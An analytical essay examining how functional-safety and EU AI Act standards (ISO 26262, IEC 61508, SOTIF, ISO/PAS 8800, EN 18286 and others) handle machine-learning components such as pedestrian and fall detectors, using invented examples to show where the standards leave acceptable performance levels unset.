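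A walk-through has a similar weakness. In one, a developer takes colleagues through a specification or software step by step while they look for mistakes. Suppose a team walks through the requirement "identify pedestrians", the specification of the training images, and the few hundred lines of code that describe the network's layers. The team records and corrects every problem it finds, so the record is complete. But whether the detector recognises a woman in a dark coat depends on perhaps ten million weights, and nobody on the team could tell whether a weight of 0.013 is right.

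The meeting may still be worthwhile, because someone might notice that the data specification calls only for daytime images. If the team could interpret the model, the review could be very effective. Salay and Czarnecki observe that everybody is an expert at recognising pedestrians, so a reviewer could spot bad logic without any specification. They propose a new requirement to check why the model passed or failed each test, since a detector that has learned to recognise crossings instead of people would pass every test at a crossing. The explanation would have to describe the model's actual reasoning rather than give a plausible justification generated afterwards.

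The rules on architecture leave room for the same problem. ISO 26262 lets two independent components share a requirement at lower ASILs. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to a neural network with a separate encoder for each type of sensor, so that one encoder can continue if another fails. In the implementation it describes, however, the system projects laser-scanner data onto the camera image and a single model processes the combination, so a defect in that model would affect both sensors. The design resembles the intended redundancy on a diagram, but the lower ASILs are justified only if the components are independent. The paper presents a concept without test results and leaves the verification of independence to future work.

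### Definitions that leave out part of the danger

The strongest findings from clause-by-clause reading concern definitions, because these determine what developers must examine. ISO 26262 defines a hazard as arising from a malfunction. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* points out that a driver may stop watching the road because the assistance system seems smarter than it is. That driver could crash even if nothing malfunctioned. The paper recommends broadening the definition to include harm from the interaction between people and the vehicle.

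Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, find a similar problem with controllability. The standard defines it by the driver's timely reactions, but a robotaxi has no driver. An analyst can always choose the worst class, C3, but then the scale no longer distinguishes a car with a good emergency fallback from a car with none. Shinde and colleagues propose rating how reliably the car can hand over to a fallback, such as pulling onto the shoulder, in the time available. Because the shoulder may be blocked, they separate the capability claimed for the design from the capability that tests support in a given scene. They leave developers to set the thresholds between classes according to the type of vehicle, the operating conditions and the stakeholders' tolerance of risk, so their definition would still leave the acceptable failure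 rate open.

### What IEC 61508 says about AI

The general standard, IEC 61508, makes no recommendation for or against AI at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4, according to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer's blog post. Lundteigen's university course text, *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, goes further and states that the 2010 edition does not permit AI. But the same text explains that "not recommended" means the standard strongly advises against a technique and a developer who uses it anyway should justify the choice. A developer with a good justification could therefore still conform.

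The entry is also narrower than either summary suggests. Its full name is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and it is one row in a table of software architecture techniques, listed among methods for detecting faults and recovering from them. As worded, it concerns AI that corrects faults in a system and doesn't directly address a neural network that recognises people. Reading it as a general ban on machine learning goes far beyond that wording.

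Other parts of IEC 61508 have nearly the same effect as the row on AI. Lundteigen lists four properties that the standard expects of software and that are hard to show for AI: a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity, and predictable behaviour. A developer would have to justify the model on each of these points even if the row didn't exist.

ISO and IEC addressed the problem in 2024 with a technical report, TR 5469, which gives guidance and sets no requirements. (The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it unchanged.) The report sorts AI technology into three classes:

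- Class I is technology that developers can build and review under the existing standards.
- Class II is technology for which the existing standards aren't sufficient, but for which developers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough.
- Class III is technology for which no such methods are known.

A second scale describes how the product uses AI, from level A1, where AI can make decisions automatically within a safety-related system, to level D, where it has no effect on the safety function. Parts of one product can belong to different classes. For example, the C++ libraries that run a neural network may belong to Class I while the trained model belongs to Class II or III.

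The boundary between Class II and Class III is important for a model that makes safety decisions, but TR 5469 gives no measurable test for it. One of its examples is a car's camera-based perception network at level A1. TR 5469 identifies desirable properties through questions such as how to specify the appearance of a pedestrian in an image, then places the network in Class II because methods for satisfying those properties are available. For the data specification, the methods are manual curation and active learning, in which the developer uses the model to select further examples for labelling. In a second example, the developer of a warehouse robot has to determine when verification is complete. The compliance criteria are test plans, predetermined stopping criteria and an analysis of how the process could fail. All three are sensible, but none sets a limit on how many people the robot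 may fail to detect.

An annex to the report goes through the software techniques in IEC 61508 one by one and rejects only one outright for AI, the design of software that keeps no internal state. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki found that 40% of the unit-level techniques in ISO 26262 don't carry over, but they asked whether a technique applies to the trained model, while the annex also counts the libraries and the code describing the model. It repeatedly describes a technique as applicable to these but difficult to apply to the model itself. It also says that structural coverage and walk-throughs reveal less than they do for traditional code, and that covering the range of possible inputs can be difficult. A developer who relied on the annex could therefore apply nearly every technique to something in the product and still know little about the part that recognises people.

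*Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024), a commentary on the report, treats it as an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications.

A technical specification, TS 22440, will succeed the report. Part 1 will contain requirements for developers to use together with the applicable functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN. Part 2 contains guidance and Part 3 examples. Work on Part 1 began in May 2024, according to the project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Part 3 was still a committee draft when a round of voting and comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

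The third edition of IEC 61508, due in early 2027, may change the row on AI, which TR 5469 notes is under review for future editions. Until then, developers have to work with a 2010 table and a non-binding guidance document. Even if a row names machine learning explicitly, how it applies might remain unclear. A European railway software standard already has a row called "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", and a draft amendment described in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* is meant to clarify that the table doesn't strictly apply to support tools and to give examples of AI in areas that aren't safety-critical.

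### Who chooses the scenarios and the criterion under SOTIF

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, comes much closer to the question of whether a detector finds people. It sorts scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: An adult crosses in daylight, and the detector reliably sees them. | Area 2: The sun is low behind a pedestrian, and the developers know that the detector struggles. |
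| **Unknown** | Area 4: Nobody thought of a person in a carnival costume, but the detector copes. | Area 3: Nobody thought of a person crouching to pick up a bag, and the detector misses them. |

Developers reduce area 2 by improving the system or restricting where drivers can use it. They reduce area 3 by searching for scenarios that nobody has considered, since they can only fix a problem once they know about it. Some of area 3 will always remain, and nobody can count what is in it, so developers have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

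This argument needs two quantities. The acceptance criterion sets the level of risk that counts as acceptable, and the validation target is a measurable result that would show the product meets that criterion. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at Qualcomm, 2026) lists four principles from which a maker can derive a criterion. The maker can require that the system be at least as good overall as what it replaces, that its benefits outweigh the risks it introduces, that its risk be as low as reasonably practicable, or that its added risk be small compared with the lowest natural death rate in the population. The paper claims that these principles ensure the system is no riskier than a competent human driver or the system it replaces. This claim is too strong, because a system whose makers can't reasonably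 reduce its risk any further may still drive worse than a competent person.

An invented example shows how much the choices matter. Suppose a maker has tested a pedestrian detector so thoroughly that it knows the miss rate in each type of encounter:

| Scenario | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Misses per million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult in daylight | 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 7 |
| Adult on a lit street at night | 25% | 1 in 25,000 | 10 |
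| Child stepping out between parked cars | 4% | 1 in 2,000 | 20 |
| Person in a wheelchair on an unlit street | 1% | 1 in 200 | 50 |
| **All encounters** | 100% | | **87** |

If the acceptance criterion is 50 misses per million, the detector fails. If nobody thought of the wheelchair user, the last scenario is in area 3 and the maker never tests it. The measured rate then falls to 37 per million, and the detector passes. It would also pass with all four scenarios if the maker had derived a criterion of 100 per million from an older and worse braking system. With a criterion of 30, it would fail with or without the wheelchair scenario. The same detector misses the same number of people in all these cases.

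A numerical criterion isn't necessarily demanding, either. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. This would allow 1,500 events a year for 100,000 cars that each drive 15,000 kilometres a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on what counts as an undesired event, which the maker also has to define.

### Hazards from components rated "QM"

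The same paper argues that perception software can cause hazards even if ISO 26262 assigns it no ASIL. Its example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A learned perception component helps determine whether the car is on a suitable road. If it mistakes a similar road next to a motorway for the motorway, the car offers the feature, the driver accepts, and the car may leave its lane and hit another vehicle.

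The paper rates unintended activation as S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. These add up to 6, so the hazard is rated QM (quality management) instead of being assigned an ASIL. The stated reason is that the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe. But a driver who trusts the car to recognise a motorway may not know that the road is unsuitable.

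Their SOTIF analysis gives the same hazard the same severity and controllability scores. Under ISO 21448, as they read it, any hazard that scores above zero on both scales needs an assessment of the remaining risk, however rare the situation. A developer who dropped every QM component from the safety analysis would therefore miss a hazard that ISO 21448 requires someone to examine.

This argument about the texts is sound, and it corrects a real misunderstanding if, as the paper reports, some people in the industry treat QM components as irrelevant to SOTIF. It doesn't establish that such components often hurt people. At the decisive step, the paper assumes that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptance criterion in order to show how a developer would respond. It presents no crash data or measured error rates.

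Their proposed requirements also show how much work remains after a developer sets numerical limits. One requirement allows the component one false classification in ten hours of driving, which at 100 km/h is one per 1,000 kilometres. That is 1,000 times the example target of one undesired event per million kilometres, so the developer would still have to show that no more than one false classification in 1,000 leads to an undesired event.

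### ISO/PAS 8800 and the missing link to an ASIL

ISO/PAS 8800 fills many of the gaps that the earlier studies found. It sets out a life cycle for AI systems that starts with a safety argument and continues after the product is on sale. As Abbaspour and colleagues describe it, developers derive safety requirements for the AI system from several sources, including the definition of its possible inputs and weaknesses discovered in operation. They link each safety requirement to data requirements in both directions. For a detector that must work at night, an assessor could trace that requirement to a specified set of night images and back. If developers modify the AI system after release, it needs new approval before it returns to operation.

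Skoglund and colleagues add that developers may have to revise the safety requirements if the AI system can't meet them, perhaps because suitable training data are hard to find. Developers can then restrict the operating conditions or add a different type of sensor. This is reasonable engineering, but the assessor then also has to check that the developer compensated for the weaker requirement elsewhere.

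*Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025), from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for not defining how an AI system should achieve an ASIL. ISO 26262 has tables of recommended methods for conventional software at each ASIL, but an engineer who has trained a model to ASIL B requirements has no such table to show a customer. CARIAD's scheme defines properties such as robustness for each stage of development and rates test methods by how effectively they achieve those properties. More effective methods receive a higher ASIL. Volkswagen developers who use the scheme say it helped them find gaps in their training data.

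The complaint is fair, because a supplier and a carmaker have no common scale for settling disagreements about how much evidence is enough. But CARIAD's scheme wouldn't tie an ASIL to a miss rate. Two teams could apply equally effective tests and produce detectors of very different quality, unless the scheme also specified the results a detector must achieve. An ASIL for conventional software doesn't guarantee a failure rate either, so a table for AI would extend the existing arrangement and its main weakness.

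Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by assigning the ASIL to a component other than the learned model. Skoglund and colleagues examine a model that estimates the charge of an electric car's battery. A wrong estimate could lead to overcharging and, in the extreme case, a fire. A simple conventional monitor therefore checks voltage and temperature and can block the model's output. Engineers can develop this monitor under ISO 26262 and give it the high integrity level. Skoglund and colleagues stress that some safety requirements still apply to the model if the monitor can't handle all of the model's failures. For a pedestrian detector, missing a person is a failure that such a monitor can't handle.

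### The standards' defenders

Defenders of these standards can reply that the developer who reported 100% coverage after one photograph hasn't conformed. The coverage clause's stated purposes are to evaluate whether the test cases are complete and to demonstrate that the software does nothing unintended. If coverage is insufficient, the developer must add tests or give a rationale. Testing with one photograph of an empty road achieves neither purpose, and a competent assessor would reject it.

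According to Radlak and colleagues, most of whom work at the safety consultancy exida, ISO 26262 requires a developer to either produce the documents for each step or argue convincingly that the step is unnecessary. They consider the standard's vagueness an advantage. For example, it requires fault-injection tests without defining them in detail, so engineers can work out an equivalent for a neural network. They go through the required documents and show where a developer would record the data requirements, the labelling process and the evaluation of the model. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 go further and explicitly require an argument about the remaining risk. On this view, treating the standards as checklists misapplies them.

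The defenders are right about the texts, and their reply weakens any conclusion drawn from the 40% figure alone. But the reply makes conformity depend on the quality of an argument, and the clauses give little help in judging it. Radlak and colleagues leave performance levels and pass/fail criteria outside the scope of their proposal. An assessor who thinks 5,000 night images are too few, or that the maker should have compared its system with a better one, can't cite a number in the standard.

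The reply also requires a great deal of assessors. Lundteigen describes independent assessments of safety systems in the process industry, where one or two people typically prepare for a few days and spend one or two days on site. They spot-check the main documents, often with a checklist, and one sample question is whether the program has comments explaining complex functions. Assessments of cars may take longer. Even so, an assessor can confirm in minutes that a rationale for the choice of scenarios exists, but to notice that the developers forgot wheelchair users, the assessor must think of a scenario that a whole development team missed.

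## What the EU AI Act standards require of a system

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, those that could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. These include systems that help run critical infrastructure, screen job applicants or support the police. Under the Act, the provider of such a system is the company that develops it and markets it under its own name.

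The Act states many of its requirements as aims. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write harmonised standards that specify the details. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is drafting them.

The Act leaves road vehicles largely to the EU's vehicle-approval laws, so this section uses a fall detector as its example instead of a pedestrian detector. One of the committee's drafts mentions such a device, which raises an alarm when someone falls. Suppose a provider sells one to care homes and the law treats it as high-risk. Suppose also that it misses 30 of every 100 falls, although a competent team could reduce that to 5. The question for each standard is whether this provider could satisfy it without improving the detector.

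### The standards and their status

JTC 21 had published 18 documents by July 2026 and was working on 35 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. The table shows the latest recorded stage of the documents most relevant to high-risk systems. A draft goes first to the working group, then to public enquiry, where national standards bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment. A formal vote normally follows.

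| Standard | Subject | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In the Official Journal, with effect from 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public enquiry, May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public enquiry, from 7 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Public enquiry, from 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 and -3 | Transparency; human oversight | In development, July 2026 |
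| prEN 18229-4 and -5 | Accuracy; robustness | Separate projects, begun 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development, July 2026 |

The standards for accuracy and robustness matter most for the fall detector, and they are among the least advanced. In February 2026 the two topics shared one document, prEN 18229-2. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the working group's final version was expected to go to the Commission at about that time. By July, part 2 covered transparency instead. In August the German standards body DIN opened new records for accuracy as part 4 and robustness as part 5. The committee may not be starting again, since it already had a text to divide, but neither part had a recorded enquiry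 date.

In the meantime, providers have guidance such as the accuracy guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor. The guide isn't binding, and it still refers to the joint document by its old number.

### What EN 18286 asks a provider to do

A quality management system is the set of responsibilities, procedures and records through which a company controls how it makes its products. CEN-CENELEC's draft *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025) went to public enquiry in October 2025. CEN-CENELEC revised it before publication, so the final wording may differ. Under the draft, a provider must:

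1. determine which legal requirements apply to its AI systems, and review the list systematically;
2. decide which systems the quality management system covers;
3. write a strategy for complying with the law, including the rules on monitoring products after sale and on reporting serious incidents;
4. choose a way to comply with each of the Act's essential requirements, which concern risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

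Further clauses cover management responsibility, staff competence, design and development, verification and validation, suppliers, changes to the system, and correction of nonconformities. Even if the fall detector's provider did most of this very well, by appointing a compliance manager, training staff, controlling every software version and keeping excellent records, the detector would still miss 30 falls in 100.

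The draft's definition of quality is its best protection against such a product. ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, includes customers' expectations in quality, while the draft defines quality as fulfilling the regulatory requirements. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* explains that this means complying with the whole Act, which is product safety law. A detector whose accuracy isn't appropriate therefore lacks quality in the draft's sense, however good its records are.

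The draft doesn't specify what accuracy is appropriate. Under it, a provider can meet each essential requirement through harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal, common specifications adopted by the Commission, other standards, or other technical solutions. No harmonised standard on accuracy exists yet. In the draft's example of the last option, the provider of a fall detector uses a solution developed in-house, or one recommended by an industry body, on the basis of an in-depth risk assessment. That solution supplies the specific requirements for conformity, so the provider may write the accuracy requirement that its own product has to meet.

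Under the draft's definitions, validation should expose a weak requirement that verification would miss. Verification confirms, with objective evidence, that a system fulfils its specified requirements. If the provider has specified "detect at least 70% of falls", a detector that does so passes. Validation adds the condition that the requirements are adequate for the intended purpose, so someone has to ask whether 70% is enough for a care home. The detector should fail at this point. However, the provider also defines the intended purpose, and 70% looks much better for a device that "supplements regular checks by staff" than for one that replaces them.

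The clauses on monitoring after sale give a second chance to catch the problem. The draft counts a death or serious harm to someone's health as a serious incident if the system directly or indirectly led to it. If a resident dies after lying undetected on the floor for hours, the provider may have to report it even if the detector met its specification. Less serious misses are easier to overlook, because a nonconformity is a failure to fulfil a requirement, and a detector specified to catch 70% of falls can miss one without violating that requirement.

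### The vote, the citation and Annex ZA

The draft failed its enquiry. ETUC reports that too few national members supported it, both by number and when weighted by population, and that it received 1,288 comments. The project editor proposed a resolution for each comment, and the committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London to consider objections to these. A formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and it became applicable on 14 October, after the Official Journal published the Commission's Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

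According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the substance of a standard before citing it, to check that it accurately reflects the Act.

The scope of the resulting presumption of conformity depends on Annex ZA, which relates the standard's clauses to the legal requirements they are meant to cover. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, which announced the published text, names Article 17, on quality management systems, as the main requirement the standard helps providers meet. Accuracy comes under a separate article, Article 15. Under the 2025 draft, too, the provider complies with the quality management requirements "in accordance with this document" but with the essential requirements, which include accuracy, by one of the four routes.

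The fall detector's provider can therefore follow EN 18286 and presume that its quality management system is lawful, but it can't presume that its detector is accurate enough. A care home could easily miss the difference. In its announcement, CEN-CENELEC calls the standard "a fundamental step to demonstrate compliance" for high-risk systems and says it "changes everything". The first description is fair if the reader remembers that other steps remain, but the second is an exaggeration.

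### Risk management without a level of acceptable risk

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) deals more directly with the detector itself. It requires the provider to identify hazards, estimate the risks, reduce them, test the system and evaluate the risk that remains. As under ISO 21448, the provider chooses the criteria for accepting the remaining risk. These criteria must be objective, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

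Suppose the detector watches over 1,000 residents who each fall twice a year. It misses 600 of their 2,000 falls. Here are some objective criteria that its provider might choose:

| Criterion | Detector's result | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| At most one undetected fall per resident per year | 0.6 | Yes |
| At most 10% of falls undetected | 30% | No |
| No resident on the floor for more than an hour, given hourly checks by staff | One hour at most | Yes |
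| No worse than the best comparable product, which misses 5% | 30% | No |

Each criterion is measurable, and a provider could defend each one. The third depends entirely on the staff, so even a detector that missed every fall would meet it.

The draft does restrict this freedom. It has separate clauses on the policy for establishing criteria, the criteria for each remaining risk, and those for all remaining risks together, and an annex covers the objective evidence behind the criteria. The provider must also take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which the draft defines as what people currently accept as good practice, not necessarily the latest research. If several products on the market miss only 5% of falls, an assessor has a strong argument against a criterion that allows 30%. The argument is much weaker if the product is a new kind with no competitors, or if every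 product on the market is poor.

ISO 14971, the established standard on risk management for medical devices, takes the same approach as the AI committee. In almost the same words, it requires manufacturers to set objective criteria and lets them decide what level of risk is acceptable. The committee can reasonably argue that it followed a model regulators already know. But that model works better where doctors, regulators and manufacturers have long experience of what a device should achieve, and many AI products don't have that history.

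### Logging and cybersecurity

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 draft on logging, requires a system to be able to record events automatically. This is a technical requirement that an assessor can check on the product. The provider determines how much traceability the system needs by answering set questions about each hazardous situation. If a harm would be irreversible, for example, the provider must keep the logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it. Logged events can include changes in the accuracy of the system's predictions.

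The draft describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning to verify that it was operating within its intended purpose and in conformity with the version placed on the market. A fall detector that misses 30% of falls in a care home could pass this test if it missed the same share in the provider's tests. Its log would contain no alarms for the falls it missed, but the provider could find them by keeping the sensor data or comparing the log with the staff's accident book. The log would then help considerably in calculating the miss rate, though it wouldn't determine whether the rate is acceptable.

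CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) is the most specific of the drafts that reached enquiry. It covers particular attacks, such as corrupting the training data or crafting inputs that cause the model to make mistakes, and sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each type. It has clauses headed "Required outcomes" and "Acceptance criteria", and its stated scope includes objective criteria for judging whether a measure adequately achieves its goal.

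The document also lets a provider use an alternative if a technique isn't reasonably attainable, as long as the provider justifies it in the technical documentation. The introduction states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the document offers no guarantee against every attack. Both points are sensible, because a fixed list of defences would soon be out of date. But even strict criteria would do little for the residents of the care home, since the detector misses people because it isn't good enough, not because anyone is attacking it.

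### Data and bias

The dataset standard, prEN 18284, deals with one likely cause of the misses. ETUC describes it as defining metrics and a method for assessing whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. If the provider trained the detector on young volunteers falling onto gym mats, a serious assessment should show that the data don't represent 85-year-olds who slide slowly out of a chair.

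Good data do not guarantee a good model. A provider could collect excellent recordings from 50 care homes and then train a model too small to learn the difference between falling and sitting down. The detector would perform badly even though the dataset would pass. A model trained on untidy data may also work well, and a proper test would show this.

The draft on bias, prEN 18283, covers bias in the data and bias that results from design choices such as the algorithm. According to DIN, its scope includes bias that the provider and the deployer (the organisation using the system, here the care home) don't want "according to their specification of the AI system". Three invented detectors show what a comparison between groups can and can't reveal:

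| Detector | Men's falls missed | Women's falls missed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 15% | 10 points |
| B | 30% | 30% | None |
| C | 5% | 5% | None |

Detector B shows no disparity, but it is worse than A for everyone. A provider could turn A into B by making it less sensitive to falls among both men and women, which would remove the disparity but harm both groups. An accuracy requirement is therefore needed as well as bias management. Because the scope refers to the specification, a provider that never specified equal performance for men and women could argue that A's disparity isn't unwanted. But the scope also places the work in the context of the Act, whose protection of fundamental rights would count against that argument.

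*Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of European standards bodies under the Act, discusses the limits of standardising this subject under the headings of feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights. The table illustrates the legitimacy problem. Whether a provider should accept a slightly higher overall miss rate to narrow the gap between men and women is a question about fairness that engineering expertise doesn't settle.

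### Why the accuracy standard can hardly contain a number

According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the accuracy part will contain terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, and is "not specific to any particular sector". It must therefore cover fall detectors, recruitment software and systems that look for faces in a crowd. If the committee required every high-risk system to be right at least 99% of the time, the same threshold would apply to all of these.

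A year has 525,600 minutes. Imagine a resident who falls in two of them, and score the detector on whether it gives the right answer for each minute:

| Device | Wrong minutes per year | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Battery removed, never raises an alarm | 2 | 99.9996% |
| Catches both falls, one false alarm a day | 365 | 99.93% |

Both devices pass, and the dead one gets the higher score. If the committee instead required a system to catch 95% of the events it looks for, a device that sounded its alarm continuously would score 100%. A sensible requirement needs at least two numbers, one for missed falls and one for false alarms. The right balance depends on how badly a missed fall can hurt someone and on how many false alarms the night staff can answer before they start to ignore them.

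Those numbers wouldn't carry over to another product. Suppose face-matching software wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons. It will produce a false match about once in every 1,000 searches of a database of 100 people, but about ten in every search of a database of a million. The same software may therefore be adequate for the door of a small office and useless to a police force with a large database. For recruitment software, people may not even agree on which candidates it should have selected.

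Robustness, the ability to keep working when conditions vary, has the same difficulty. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness depends on context, so an assessor must first specify which aspect of performance should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which disturbances the system must withstand ("robustness to what"). The fall detector, for example, might need to keep detecting the same share of falls despite darkness, blankets and walking frames. The use case, the data and the type of model all affect which tests and measures make sense.

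*Lost in Vagueness* also compares the planned standards with the Commission's request for them. In that request, the Commission recognised that providers need at least a range of technical options to assess and implement in light of the system's purpose. The planned standards focused on covering all sectors and didn't yet offer that level of detail. The paper proposes a layered framework, with general rules at the top and more specific ones for particular contexts below. The criticism dates from November 2025, before robustness became a separate part, and the committee could still respond to it. It concerns how useful the texts are to providers and assessors, and doesn't show that vague texts have led to worse products.

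The standard writers had good reason not to set a general threshold. It would be too low for some products and impossible for others to meet, and for the fall detector it might reward the wrong design. It makes sense for a general standard to fix the method and leave the number to people who know the product. The risk management draft allows for this by noting that other standards or regulations can require specific methods for particular systems. CEN-CENELEC says that harmonised standards help turn regulation into usable engineering practice, and even a standard without thresholds can do that. For example, a small company that has never written a test plan will probably build a better detector if it has to write one.

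The committee is also working on ways to measure performance. ETUC describes a draft that defines evaluation methods for language-processing systems and gives guidance on selecting, implementing and interpreting them. A separate project, prEN 18281, covers evaluation methods for computer vision. These documents could make results comparable. If every provider of camera-based fall detectors had to report its miss rate on the same kind of test, a care home could see that one product misses 30% of falls and another 5%. The Act already requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, so buyers should at least be able to see a poor result.

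This defence works only if a sector standard or a regulator sets the number. Otherwise the provider sets it, and has a commercial interest in choosing a figure that the product already meets. An assessor can challenge the figure as inappropriate but can't cite a clause that the product has violated.

### The accelerated procedure

The committee fell behind schedule, and in October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments before the public enquiry.

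The boards also allowed a draft that gets a positive result at enquiry to skip the formal vote and go straight to publication. Immediately after publication, the committee starts work on the next version, in which it addresses the comments from the enquiry.

The draft of EN 18286 failed its enquiry, so the committee had to deal with the 1,288 comments before a formal vote. If the draft had narrowly passed, CEN-CENELEC could have published it before the committee dealt with them. Some comments were no doubt minor, but others may have identified clauses that a provider could satisfy too easily. Providers could have relied on the published text until the next version was ready.

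CEN-CENELEC calls the measure exceptional and temporary, and justifies it by the urgent need for standards that support the Act. It notes that the enquiry stays open to all national members and stakeholders, and that JTC 21 has had the widest participation in the history of European AI standardisation. As a further check, the Commission reviews standards before citing them and can withhold the presumption of conformity from one with a serious defect. Delay also has a real drawback, because without harmonised standards each provider has to work out for itself what the Act requires.

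The procedure didn't fully resolve the delays either. Catalogue entries for the drafts give January 2027 as the publication date for cybersecurity and May 2027 for logging. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho also called on the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent.

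### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A care home comparing fall detectors may also come across a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. Companies can already obtain one, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these management systems. The auditor examines how the company governs its work with AI, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and improvements.

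The certificate applies to the organisation's management system, not to any detector it sells. Suppose two certified companies both review their test results every quarter, as their procedures require. One finds a miss rate of 5%, and the other finds 30% and records a plan to improve. Both have followed their procedures and may keep their certificates. If the first company later replaces its model with a worse one, its certificate doesn't automatically change, provided it managed the replacement properly.

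CEN and CENELEC have considered adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but ETUC reports that they don't intend it to be harmonised under the AI Act. EN 18286 is intended to fill that role. The two standards overlap, and the 2025 draft of EN 18286 includes an annex matching their clauses, but their aims differ. EN 18286 ties quality to the Act's requirements and to protecting people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 gives organisations a general framework for managing AI responsibly. Conformity with either standard doesn't certify that a particular product performs well enough, for example that a fall detector catches enough falls.

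To judge the product, an assessor would start by testing a specified version of the detector on falls by people like those who will use it, counting the misses and false alarms, and comparing the results with limits set beforehand. In early 2026, ISO and IEC were voting on whether to begin a standard closer to this, ISO/IEC 26582, on assessing the "functional correctness" of an AI system. The proposal covers requirements and guidance for the assessment, so someone would probably still have to decide how many missed falls are too many.

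## Experiments on self-assessment and on paid auditors

Researchers have run experiments to learn what happens when people put a real model through an assessment and whether an outside assessor would report a problem, since neither can be learned from reading a standard. The best experiment on outside assessors concerns factories in India rather than AI.

### An art installation goes through an assessment

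The AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, is a detailed questionnaire for judging whether an AI application is trustworthy. It covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessor describes the system and rates how much harm a failure could do in each dimension. For each dimension that matters, the assessor works through the objectives, the criteria for meeting them and the measures taken, then looks for conflicts between dimensions. The catalogue isn't a harmonised standard, so passing it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

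In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) applied the catalogue to RIOT, an interactive film. A webcam photographs the viewer's face, a small neural network classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the plot changes accordingly. A wrong classification spoils the film but doesn't injure anyone. The team chose RIOT partly because its code was public and partly because emotion recognition can count as high-risk under the Act.

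They worked mainly from published documentation, since nobody maintained the network any longer. They concluded that the network was reliable enough for its purpose but needed more testing and documentation. They also found too little analysis of bias to certify it for fairness. They couldn't fix either problem, so the attempt ended without certification.

For a second attempt, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, rebuilt the network so that they could test and change it. The rebuilt baseline classified 53.9% of its validation images correctly, about twice what guessing would achieve. But testing also revealed that its confidence was only about 27%. A network like this divides 100% among the four emotions and chooses the one with the largest share, so 25% is the lowest confidence possible. The team also measured entropy, which is higher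 the more evenly the network spreads its shares $p_i$:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln p_i$$

The maximum for four classes is $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$, and the baseline scored 1.38. The team had missed this in the first attempt because the original documentation reported accuracy but not confidence. They conclude that technical testing can reveal reliability problems that a document-based assessment would miss.

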